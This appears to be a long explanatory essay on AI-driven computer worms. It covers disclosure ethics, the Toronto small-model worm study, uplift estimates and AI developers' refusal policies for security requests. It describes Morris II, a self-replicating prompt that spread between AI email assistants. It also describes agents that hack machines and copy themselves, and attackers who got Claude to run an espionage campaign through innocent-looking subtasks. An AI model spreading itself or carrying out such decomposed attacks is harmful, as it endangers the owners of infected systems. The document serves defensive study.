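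In 2026, AI made the procedure harder to follow, even for ordinary flaws. *A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed corporate security teams by revealing how many unpatched flaws their systems contained. Ari Herbert-Voss, who runs the AI security startup RunSybil, told Goldman that most organisations already had more flaws than they could realistically address. A 90-day limit works only if somebody has time to read the report, reproduce the flaw and test a patch. If AI tools send a small project a hundred valid reports in a month, the deadline for most of them may pass before anyone has started work on them.

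The later steps have become riskier too. In June 2026, Anthropic noted that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from N-days, which are flaws that are already public but remain unpatched on some devices. The Toronto team tested its worm on three machines with flaws that had become public that April and May, after the worm's AI model had finished training. Using public information, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Researchers can respond by withholding technical details for longer, but the advisory must still include enough information for people to know to install the patch.

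AI developers have tried giving defenders early access to models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organisations that maintain critical infrastructure so that they could patch their systems first, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). It isn't clear how much this helps. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti surveyed a small group of security experts and forecasters about giving vetted defenders a powerful model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondent thought this would reduce the risk from worms, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months was enough.

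### When there is nothing to patch

Some worms fit coordinated disclosure well. WannaCry, for example, depended on one flaw in one company's product. But disclosure can only lead to a patch, which people still have to install. Guan and colleagues note that a patch for the flaw had been available for months when WannaCry struck.

Shai-Hulud is a harder case. It spread with stolen keys, which the package registry accepted because they were genuine. A researcher who had foreseen this could have warned the registry's owner, who could have tightened the rules for publishing packages. But thousands of developers would still have had to protect their own keys, because no patch could do that for them.

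A worm that works out a different attack for each machine makes this problem much worse. Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, explained in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that older worms used a fixed set of flaws, so fixing those flaws stopped them. An AI-driven worm can use whatever weakness a machine has. If that weakness is the owner's mistake, such as using one password for several services, there is no vendor to notify.

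A worm that can use several weaknesses can keep spreading even when defenders have fixed each one on most machines. In the earlier worked example, the outbreak stopped growing once defenders had protected two thirds of the machines. Suppose that a worm can use any one of four unrelated weaknesses, and that defenders have fixed each of them on 90 percent of machines. The share of machines free of all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, which is slightly too low to stop the outbreak from growing. With ten weaknesses, the share falls to about 35 percent.

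Sometimes the vendor exists but probably won't help. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimated that small AI models may be only months from being able to copy themselves between cheap household devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes. They based the estimate on Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly these boxes. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic warns of AI ‘worms’ spreading across smart gadgets* (2026) reported that they called the estimate rough because it rested on one type of gadget and one past outbreak. Even if the estimate is right, it's hard to say who should receive the private report. Many makers of such boxes are obscure, and plenty of owners have never updated one.

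Shevlane and Dafoe give an older example from outside software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the building's whole lock system. Building owners learned something important from the publication, but most could do little about it quickly, whereas a burglar could use it the same day. Research on new kinds of worm is often closer to this case than to a report about a browser flaw.

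### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow wanted to test whether small open-weight AI models could run a worm. Experts had largely dismissed these models as too weak and unreliable, and most public concern was about the largest models, which their developers can monitor and restrict.

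The team built a prototype around one such model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and released it into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each machine had at least one planted weakness of a kind common in real companies. The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with no human directing the worm.

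On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Guan and colleagues write that it controlled 73.8 percent of the network, and Goldman, repeating this, wrote of nearly three quarters of the machines. The correct share is 70 percent. They divided 23.1 by 31.3, which gives the share of identified weaknesses that the worm went on to exploit. They did divide by all 33 machines to calculate that 61.8 percent received a copy. The error is small and doesn't affect the conclusion.

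Individual attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time. The totals are higher because other copies of the worm kept returning to machines that earlier attacks had failed to infect. It took about five days to reach half the network, which is slow for a worm. The number of infected machines rose at a fairly steady rate at first and then levelled off, whereas the textbook model predicts accelerating growth. A network of 33 machines is too small to show which pattern would hold on a large one.

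One of the most alarming claims is that the worm can run entirely on its victims' hardware, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The main runs didn't fully test this because the team had only 30 graphics processors, which all the copies shared. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts, so it can do this, but not reliably. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the speeds in the main experiment may be too high.

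### What the Toronto team withheld

Guan and colleagues open their paper with an ethics discussion, before the introduction. They left out how they organised the model's reasoning, which tools it could use and most of the implementation. They say on the project's website that they also withheld the model's name. For each detail, they considered whether removing it would stop other researchers from understanding the threat.

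The team also gave the worm no means of hiding, and declined to make improvements that would have made it harder to detect but weren't needed to show that the threat was real. Leaving out a feature is a stronger precaution than redacting it, since nobody can leak or steal a feature that doesn't exist. It also fits the older professional habit of building nothing more dangerous than is needed to answer the research question.

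The team had no vendor to notify, so it sought guidance from several university offices and told a number of Canadian government bodies about the threat before publishing. The University of Toronto describes the government bodies as national science, security and defence bodies. These institutions could advise on what to release and could start preparing, but none could issue a patch. Notification therefore did less than usual to reduce the risk, and there was no obvious point when publishing would have become safe.

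The Toronto team published anyway, arguing that similar work was probably under way elsewhere, including among criminals and hostile states, and that defenders couldn't prepare for a threat they thought impossible. The team even said that staying silent would have been unethical. In their framework for judging such decisions, Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publication matters less if attackers would soon discover the same thing themselves. But they reject the excuse that another research group would publish it anyway, because every group could say the same. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The Toronto argument passes that test reasonably well, since it relies on what attackers are likely to do and comes with a redaction policy that other groups could adopt.

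The framework also suggests that a paper like this most helps attackers who could apply the method but not invent it. An expert could do the work without the paper, and a beginner couldn't use it at all. The missing details should slow down the people in between.

Guan and colleagues do not plan to release the worm's code publicly. They were working with the university on a process for qualified researchers to request it for defensive work, subject to vetting and an agreement on its use. They promised to release the test network openly so that others could try defences on it.

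Access on request has been tried before in AI research, but it didn't last long. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the case of Grover, a 2019 model that wrote fake news so that others could learn to detect it. Its makers at first gave the largest version only to researchers who emailed them, then released it to everyone several months later. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model the same year, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Redacting the Toronto worm will probably only delay misuse, but the delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

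### How others received the study

Some of the publicity overstated the evidence. The university's announcement said the worm could seize control of an entire network, though on average it failed to take over about ten of the 33 machines. The Star, which carried a New York Times report, described a worm that could quickly spread mayhem throughout the internet.

Several security professionals thought the laboratory setup had made it easy for the worm to spread. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing firm Dvuln, told Goldman that the targets were intentionally vulnerable, while real companies have monitoring, authentication barriers and other obstacles that could change the outcome dramatically. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, made a similar point in The Star, adding that AI systems are clumsy and do odd things that can set off alarms. O'Reilly also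 noted that a worm carrying its own model has to move very large files between machines, which defenders could notice.

Guan and colleagues concede most of this. Their network had no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine could reach every other, which they call a worst case. Their results show that a small model can find and use realistic weaknesses and then copy itself, but not how far it would get against a company's defenses. O'Reilly and Lahav both expected the technology to improve, so they were mainly disputing how soon the danger would arrive.

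Others thought the study deserved the attention. Gary McGraw, head of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, told Goldman that it was bigger than Mythos because it showed what a freely available model could do by relentlessly looking for bugs. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie called it a wake-up call. Lie is a professor at the same university and had commented on the manuscript, so his support is informed but not quite independent. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI worms mark a new era of adaptive cyberattacks* argued that anyone watching the criminal underground had seen the capability coming, and that the paper only settled whether such a worm could be built.

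Without the code, the tools or the name of the model, outsiders can't repeat the experiment to check the result. Because the worm could alter its own code, the team didn't rely on its logs alone and inspected the machines independently. But the same people designed the worm, the network and the checks. Once the test network is released, others will be able to judge how hard the targets were, but they still won't be able to tell how much of the success came from the model and how much from the software around it. That matters a great deal for the claim that small models are dangerous.

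In later independent experiments, Zhou and Freeman found that models of roughly this class could already complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. That is compatible with the Toronto result if the surrounding software compensated for those mistakes, as Guan and colleagues say it did. If so, the withheld part matters most both to a scientist trying to verify the study and to someone trying to copy the worm. No redaction can give the scientist what they need without also helping the person copying the worm, so the plan for vetted access is very important to the study's credibility.

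### Other choices about disclosure

Researchers had faced a milder version of the problem in 2024, when a team from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit created Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. Elgan reports in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* that it used a self-replicating prompt, which is text that causes an AI model to reproduce it, and that the team tested it on models including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Morris II spread between AI email assistants as they read and forwarded messages. Unlike the Toronto worm, it didn't break into the underlying computers.

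The Morris II team informed OpenAI and Google, which is the first step of coordinated disclosure. But the weakness lay largely in how other companies' email applications passed strangers' text to a model and then acted on the output. OpenAI and Google could make their models more resistant but couldn't repair every application built on them, so there was no single patch to wait for before publishing.

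Palisade Research was far more open than the Toronto team when it published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Palisade, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had AI agents break into test machines and install copies of themselves, and it publicly linked its source code. Anyone can check the work, which answers the complaint about verification, but nobody vets the people who download the code. The two teams built different things, so the same policy might not suit both, but the contrast shows how much currently depends on each team's judgement. Guan and colleagues want the field to agree on rules for redaction and access, borrowing from biosecurity, where reviewers have long had to decide which details of dangerous experiments to print.

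In the eNCA interview, Papernot also called for mandatory reporting of security incidents at AI companies, complaining that researchers learn only what developers choose to release. Such reporting is consistent with withholding the worm's design, because a report of an attack and the traces it left can be very useful to defenders without explaining how to build the tool behind it.

### Explaining a paper and completing it

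Refusing to discuss the Toronto study protects nobody, because the paper is public and its authors want administrators and officials to understand it. An AI assistant can explain what the worm did, why patching one flaw wouldn't stop it and what the critics said. It can also point out that 73.8 percent is the wrong share of the network. If a hospital's network manager asks whether the worm would have worked there, the assistant can find much of the answer in the study's published limitations. The test network had no antivirus software and no internal barriers, so dividing the hospital's network into separate parts should help considerably.

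Supplying what the authors left out is a different task. Someone might ask which model the team probably used, what tools the worm would have needed or how to organise its reasoning. The answers aren't in the paper, so an assistant that provided them would be designing part of a worm, even though the questions can sound like ordinary ones about a difficult paper. Redaction works only because filling the gaps takes skill and time. An assistant can provide both, and people in the middle range of ability gain most from such help. By answering, the assistant would undo a decision the authors made with advice from their university and government, and it would do so without having vetted the person asking.

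A useful test is whether the answer follows from what the authors published. An assistant can give the share of machines controlled, which is a matter of division, and can compare the worm with WannaCry. Supplying a working substitute for a missing component fails the test, even if the user calls it a summary or asks only for an educated guess. A guess may also be wrong, and presenting it as an account of the paper misleads the student. It is better to say that the authors withheld the detail on purpose, and to explain why.

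An assistant should respect an omission only if the missing piece would help someone make a worm work. The authors' stated reason for withholding it is good but not conclusive evidence of that. Authors also leave things out to save space, to protect a product or because they forgot, and readers have good reason to want many of those things. If a paper on outbreaks skips a step in a derivation, an assistant should fill it in. An assistant can also point out when a vendor gives no evidence for its claims about a security product.

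The opposite mistake is to treat anything public as harmless. An assistant could combine fragments from several papers, none of them sufficient alone, into a plan that no author published, even if each fragment is a fair summary. Similarly, if researchers have released their code, an assistant can explain how it behaves to someone who needs to detect it, which is normal malware analysis, but making the code spread further would be developing a worm.

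Researchers with a good reason to see the withheld parts of the Toronto design have to go through the authors' vetting process, and an assistant can help them draft the research proposal, plan an isolated laboratory or prepare for an ethics review. Detection engineers can often do without the withheld parts, because Guan and colleagues published several traces that the prototype leaves, such as unusual network connections and the repeated use of stolen passwords. An assistant can help turn these traces into detection rules while passing on the authors' warning that a later worm might not leave the same ones.

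This policy will exclude some honest scientists who are trying to verify an important result, and if the vetting process is slow or never opens, they will have no other way to get the material. That would be a good reason to press the university to open the process, but it wouldn't justify an assistant giving the same material to everyone who asks.

The same distinction applies to an ordinary flaw while its details are still being withheld. An administrator who has just read an advisory needs to know whether the company's version is affected, how urgent the patch is and what to switch off until it is installed. An assistant can answer these questions from the advisory. Working out the attack that the advisory omits would shorten the weeks the researcher allowed for people to install the patch.

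## How much an answer helps an attacker

Much of what an assistant could say about worms is of little use to an attacker, who already knows it or could look it up in minutes. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the assistant's help than with what they already have. A developer who ignores uplift will block textbook explanations, and may also miss an ordinary-looking request for debugging help that would turn a broken worm into a working one.

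### Uplift and the moving baseline

The expected extra harm from answering a request is roughly

m × (p₁ − p₀) × H

where:

- m is the fraction of people sending the request who would try to do harm with the answer;
- p₀ is the chance that such a person succeeds without the answer;
- p₁ is the chance that they succeed with it;
- H is the damage if they succeed.

Uplift is the middle term. Suppose that a worm would do $100 million of damage (H), that one asker in 10,000 is malicious, and that an answer raises that person's chance of success from 1 percent (p₀) to 2 percent (p₁). Each answer then adds $100 of expected harm, which many legitimate uses would justify. Explaining how the Morris worm spread leaves p₁ almost equal to p₀, so it adds almost no expected harm even if H is large. Debugging a worm that nearly works might raise the chance of success from 1 to 50 percent. If one in ten people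 who ask for that is malicious, each answer adds about $4.9 million of expected harm. Nobody knows the real values, but because the terms multiply, a request that is bad on several of them is far worse than one that is bad on only one.

An answer can also help an attacker who would have succeeded without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people who misused its Claude models, assesses uplift by speed, scale and depth. If an attacker finishes a worm in a week instead of a year, defenders have much less time to patch.

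The baseline, p₀, changes as tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used piece of Java software. If a jailbreak had let a model find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a lot and the jailbreak would rate as serious. A jailbreak with the same effect would rate at the bottom of the scale today, because every scanner now detects the flaw and the attacker would gain nothing.

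This zero applies only to *finding* the flaw. Building a worm that uses the flaw is a separate task with its own baseline, and help with that can still provide uplift even when the flaw is public. A flaw's age also affects H, because fewer machines remain unpatched as time passes. *Navigating Dual-Use*, a post by the AI security company Irregular, suggests that a developer might reasonably refuse requests for attack code for a flaw published this week but allow them for one that most systems patched years ago. That seems too permissive for worms, which can search for the machines that were never patched.

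Developers also disagree about which baseline to use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers make no significant use of AI, and counts any risk above that level as added. Anthropic's scale compares a jailbreak with whatever tools are available at the time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers have no shared baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that every model can look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a novice has a 1 percent chance of building a working worm without AI, and each of six successive models adds 2 percentage points. Every developer can truthfully report an uplift of 2 points, but the novice's chance has risen to 13 percent.

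The right baseline for judging a single request is what an attacker could do today without the answer, because that determines whether a refusal would prevent anything. What attackers could do before AI is a more useful baseline for people deciding whether to release the next model.

### What experiments have measured

The best way to measure how much an AI model helps attackers is to give it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the results. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a study conducted at the research institute RAND for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, and half of the participants had chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

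The chatbots' effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone failed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the chatbots raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests the chatbots mainly helped them get started or kept them from giving up.

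Those results were already out of date when RAND published them in May 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available that April (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person running it needed no security expertise. People with 2025 chatbots had mostly failed the harder challenges after eight hours. Nobody was defending the target systems, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on a well-run company, but it shows how quickly an estimate of p₀ can become outdated.

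It is less clear who gains most. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported on a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. This is the opposite of RAND's tentative finding about novices, though a competition is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

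*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. It scored each account from 0 to 100 on the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The attackers' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 percent of the variation. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught, and the scores depend partly on judgement. Still, the weak correlation is a reason not to assume that an attacker who seems clumsy is harmless.

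Guru and colleagues add their three components instead of multiplying them, partly because of a case that applies directly to worms. An inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent could accidentally produce an attack that could spread by itself. Because the user has no bad intent, multiplying the components would give a score of zero. The formula above has the same weakness if m counts only malicious people, so for self-propagating code it should also count people who might let a worm escape by accident.

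### Five dimensions of a request

An assistant can't run a trial before each answer, so it has to estimate uplift from features of the request. In February 2026, Linder, Segal and colleagues proposed five such features in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of the team worked at Irregular, and the UK's AI Security Institute paid for part of the research. They began with a case in which three leading models refused one request but carried out another that asked for exactly the same actions and opened with different words.

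*Offensive action contribution* is the share of an attack that the model would carry out if it answered in full. The four levels are none or almost none (checking a program for typing errors), minimal (looking for common security flaws), meaningful (writing an attack for any flaw found), and full or near-full (also finding targets and launching the attack). Raters consider the work that remains, because one remaining step can be harder than all the others. If an answer could serve several kinds of attack, they rate it on the one it would contribute to most.

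*Offensive risk* is the harm to expect if the person asking is malicious, rated on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. It depends on how far the harm could spread, how soon it would occur, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely defenders are to notice in time. Worms are high-risk in at least their spread and the difficulty of reversing their harm, for the same reasons that Morris's worm was impossible to recall.

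*Technical complexity* is the level of security expertise shown in the answer, regardless of what the user already knows. The levels are non-expert, apprentice (about one to three years' experience), practitioner (three to ten) and expert (more than ten). The framework uses complexity as a rough substitute for p₀, because a simple answer probably gives an attacker little more than an Internet search would. But a complex answer can also help an inexperienced defender do an expert's work, so complexity increases both the harm and the benefit.

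*Defensive benefit* is how much the answer could improve security, rated as negligible, moderate, significant or essential. An answer that closes one narrow gap is rated moderate, and one that configures a whole company's defences is rated essential.

*Expected frequency among legitimate users* ranges from extremely rare to extremely common. Refusing a common request inconveniences many people. A rare request is only weak evidence of bad intent, because many legitimate administrative tasks come up once a year.

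Linder and colleagues had security experts write requests ranging from benign to clearly malicious, then rate them on several dimensions while ignoring what the user claimed to intend. The experts looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but that a sensible policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they revised the definitions or added a dimension. They also dropped dimensions that didn't help distinguish requests, and stopped when they could find no more obvious pairs of this kind.

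The paper compares two nearly identical requests for instructions on making a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Established lists of attack techniques put both in the same category, but the paper's extra dimensions distinguish them. Windows administrators often need to do this, it takes little expertise, and antivirus software is likely to detect abuse. On the Cisco device, the task is rarer, harder and less likely to set off an alarm, so the experts rated that request as riskier.

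To turn the ratings into decisions, a developer has to choose a policy, which can be a short series of yes-or-no questions. Linder and colleagues give three examples without recommending any. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate, and they say it would certainly block useful defensive work. For example, an assistant following it would refuse to help improve a company's domain-name settings because that request carries medium risk, even though the answer would contribute almost nothing to an attack. The other two policies use all five dimensions and would allow that request, but they give different results in closer cases. If a common request is rated as meaningful contribution, medium risk and expert complexity, the more cautious of the two allows it when the defensive benefit is significant and refuses it when the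 benefit is only moderate.

Linder and colleagues acknowledge several limitations of their framework. It has no automatic way to rate requests, though an assistant would need one. Experienced professionals sometimes disagreed, including about whether one task required the skill of an apprentice or a practitioner, and their estimates of frequency depended heavily on where they had worked. Linder and colleagues think real usage data should replace those estimates. The framework also rates an assistant that explains how to do a task the same as an agent that does it, and it considers each request in isolation.

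Another imbalance is that Linder and colleagues add up defensive value across all users but judge offensive harm one answer at a time, on the grounds that a few capable attackers do most of the damage. This makes the two sides hard to compare. When thousands of defenders send a request every day, some attackers will send it too, and the framework doesn't count them, though the paper suggests doing so in future.

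An assistant also has more reason to ignore users' claims of good intentions than their statements of bad ones. Anyone can claim to be a defender, so the claim should carry little weight. But someone who says they want to infect a hospital has given the assistant a good reason to refuse, and it should not disregard that reason just because someone else might have made the same request.

### Four requests scored

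The table below applies the framework to four requests about self-propagating code. The scores are illustrative, and Linder and colleagues did not rate these requests.

| Request | Offensive action contribution | Offensive risk | Technical complexity | Defensive benefit | Expected frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a historical worm spread | None or almost none | Negligible | Non-expert | Moderate | Quite common |
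| Write a detection rule for a captured sample | None or almost none | Negligible | Practitioner | Significant | Quite common |
| Simulate spread on an abstract network | Minimal | Low | Apprentice | Moderate | Quite uncommon |
| Add self-spreading to a working program | Meaningful | High | Practitioner | Negligible | Extremely rare |

Even the strictest of the three example policies would answer everything here except the request to add self-spreading.

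The detection rule and the self-spreading program take about the same expertise to write, so complexity alone doesn't distinguish them. The frequency of requests would be misleading too, because few people ask for an epidemic simulation. The simulation scores "minimal" because its results might show an attacker which machines matter most to an outbreak.

The score for the defensive benefit of explaining a historical worm is the least certain. The framework measures improvements to an organisation's security, and such an explanation improves it only indirectly. If a rater scored the benefit as negligible, an assistant following the strictest policy would refuse to give information found in any encyclopaedia, so a developer using that policy would need an exception for education.

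A request to make a program spread itself scores badly even if the program is otherwise harmless. As with the good worms discussed earlier, ordinary software can do any innocent job, such as updating every computer in an office, without spreading itself. An assistant can offer to help with ordinary software instead.

### Information that is already public

One argument against refusing goes like this:

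1. The information is already public.
2. An attacker could find it elsewhere about as easily as by asking an assistant.
3. Information is the main thing an attacker lacks.
4. So answering gives no uplift.

Most questions about worms can be answered with public information, but the more advanced the information, the harder it is for an attacker to find. Irregular puts the dividing line at roughly what an undergraduate degree would cover. Many people need knowledge below that level, and anyone can look it up. Most people who need expert knowledge work for known organisations, so a developer can ask them to prove who they are.

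The weak point is the claim that attackers mainly lack information. Someone who has read everything public about a worm still has to assemble the parts, adapt them to particular machines and debug the result. RAND's two studies suggest that this work matters a lot. Nearly all the people with chatbots failed the harder challenges, even though they could ask about anything they didn't know. The agent, which could also write programs, run them and correct its mistakes, succeeded. It also used newer models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doing the work. But Sperisen and colleagues similarly argue that unskilled attackers, who used to depend on attack programs written by more capable people, can now have an agent write one on demand.

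Attackers' requests fit this account. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, although plenty of malware is free to download. This shows that public malware hadn't met their needs, but it doesn't measure how much Claude helped them.

Shai-Hulud's source code has been public since May 2026, so explaining what it does gives an attacker almost no additional help. But if registries have since closed the route the worm used, the public code no longer spreads, and an attacker would need a fix that isn't in the download to make it spread again. The more complete the public material, the more an attacker may gain from a small repair.

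### The open-weight argument

Others argue that refusals are pointless because anyone can download an open-weight model:

1. Capable open-weight models are available to everyone.
2. Their safeguards are weak or easy to remove.
3. A person whom one assistant refuses will use an open-weight model instead.
4. That model will help them about as much.
5. So refusing prevents no harm, and it gets in defenders' way.

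The first two premises are sound. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards barely interfered with the tests. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with the Anthropic models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. The Toronto worm ran entirely on an open-weight model, so no company could refuse its requests.

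The gap persisted through the autumn, but the models anyone can download became more capable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's index, six to seven months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot had matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had removed hacking data before releasing the weights, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so Kimi matched the Anthropic model despite a cut that may have weakened it.

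But not everyone who gets a refusal will switch models. Someone with little skill has to choose a model, find hardware or a company that hosts it, and connect it to tools that let it act. Chatbots are making this easier, but even small obstacles have an effect. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40 percent of those needed three or more further attempts. Aguirre and colleagues noted that this slowed them down. These people had signed up to complete the challenges, so they had more reason to persist than someone who was merely curious.

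An open-weight model won't always help an attacker as much as a closed one, and criminals seem to agree. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking attacker who went after about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed. Other groups steal the keys that give paying customers access to Claude. These thefts don't prove that attackers find open-weight models inadequate, because stolen keys also provide free computing power and an account in someone else's name. Those benefits don't explain as well why the first attacker tried more than a dozen routes to one unreleased model.

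Refusals are pointless only if two disputed premises are almost completely true: that people who are refused switch to an open-weight model, and that they succeed as often with it as they would have with the assistant. If half of them give up and the rest succeed two thirds as often, refusals prevent two thirds of the successes. Even if 90 percent switch and succeed 90 percent as often, refusals prevent 19 percent. Because a single release of a worm can cause enormous damage, that reduction is worth a fair amount of inconvenience.

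Refusals also give defenders a head start, as early access to Mythos was meant to do. The head start lasts only until open-weight models catch up, and the benefit is greatest for requests that only the strongest models can handle.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, examines policies that let AI companies relax safeguards when a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI points out that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model, and that one careless developer could lead many others to lower their standards. Standards could also fall in steps too small for anyone to notice.

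The open-weight argument is most persuasive for help that open-weight models already give well and that defenders often need, such as finding a common flaw in one's own software. Refusing that help inconveniences thousands of people and barely hinders an attacker. The argument is much less persuasive for help with building a worm, because few defenders lose anything when an assistant refuses.

### Pieces of a worm

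Someone who accepts all this might still object that most requests concern only a small piece of a program, such as a function that reads a list of addresses or one that copies a file. If an assistant should judge each request by its own content, and each answer is harmless, then the answers together should be harmless too.

The individual pieces are often ordinary programming, but they can be harmful when combined. Suppose that a project has ten parts, that all of them must work, and that an attacker has a 70 percent chance of managing each one without help. The chance of finishing the whole project is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3 percent. If an assistant makes one part certain to work, the chance rises only to about 4 percent, but if it does the same for all ten, the attacker is certain to succeed. The value of an answer also depends on what the attacker already has. If the other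 nine parts are finished, help with the last one raises the chance of success from 70 to 100 percent.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 got Claude to do most of the work of a spying operation by presenting it as small tasks that looked innocent. According to Guru and colleagues, counting the attackers' techniques would not have revealed how dangerous the group was, because dozens of medium-risk accounts had used about as many.

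An assistant should therefore read a request together with the rest of the conversation. If earlier messages show that the user is building something to spread across strangers' machines, fixing its error messages would help finish a worm. But the user can start a new conversation or open another account, and the assistant won't see the connection. Linder and colleagues accept that rating single requests can't solve this and that developers also need controls covering many requests, such as the account-level monitoring described earlier.

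Almost any piece of code could be part of a worm, so an assistant that refused on that basis could hardly help with programming. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little extra help would quickly lead to more successful attacks. Assistants can focus their refusals on the same tasks. For a worm, the obvious bottleneck is the part that gets a copy running on another machine without the owner's permission. Very few legitimate programs need that part, so an assistant that reliably withholds it can be relaxed about most of the others, such as reading a list or copying a file, which millions of programs need to do.

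## Where AI developers draw the line

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published the categories they use to decide which security requests their assistants should answer. Both want their assistants to refuse requests for a working worm. They disagree about malware analysis, which Anthropic calls benign and OpenAI lists among the tasks for users it has vetted. The general policies of other large developers are much shorter, often a line or two banning malware.

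### Anthropic's four categories

When Claude Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026 after a suspension, Anthropic explained what the model's safety classifiers were meant to block and sorted security work into four categories. The examples below are the most relevant to worms.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving, modifying or debugging a worm; "self-spreading mechanisms"; attacks through software suppliers | Block |
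| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; writing attacks on software flaws; moving between machines inside a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Malware reverse engineering; log analysis; incident response; education; questions about historical flaws | Allow |

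Anthropic's prohibited list has an entry for spreading, separate from the one for writing malware. A worm would therefore be prohibited even without a harmful payload. Welchia, for example, would count even though it installed Microsoft's patch on strangers' computers. A quine or an Avida organism shouldn't count, because it is not malware and its copies reach only machines whose owners have agreed to run them. An ordinary tool that installs updates across a company's own network shouldn't count either, since Anthropic lists patch deployment as benign.

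Anthropic prohibits these things because attackers gain far more from them than defenders do. It admits that the imbalance varies. For example, defenders regularly use techniques for avoiding detection, but Anthropic still blocks help with them because they can do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

The argument is much stronger for worms, since few defenders need a new worm. Detection engineers lose a little, because they might want to test whether a rule still catches a worm after it has been modified. They can often use real variants instead, as Harley suggested to Consumer Reports.

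Penetration testing comes closest to the boundary. A company pays a penetration tester to attack its systems, and the tester commonly uses one captured machine to reach the next. A program that did this unaided and left a copy of itself on each machine would be a worm. Fable 5's classifiers should block both, but Anthropic presents the block on penetration testing as temporary. This difference makes sense because a client can authorise a tester to attack a list of machines and the tester can stop at the end of the list, while a worm may keep spreading to other machines.

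Anthropic also considers what attackers can already do. Fable 5 may look for flaws that other widely available models would find, but its classifiers should stop it from finding those that only a top expert could. The prohibition on worms has no similar allowance, so it applies even if another model would write the same worm.

### The safety margin

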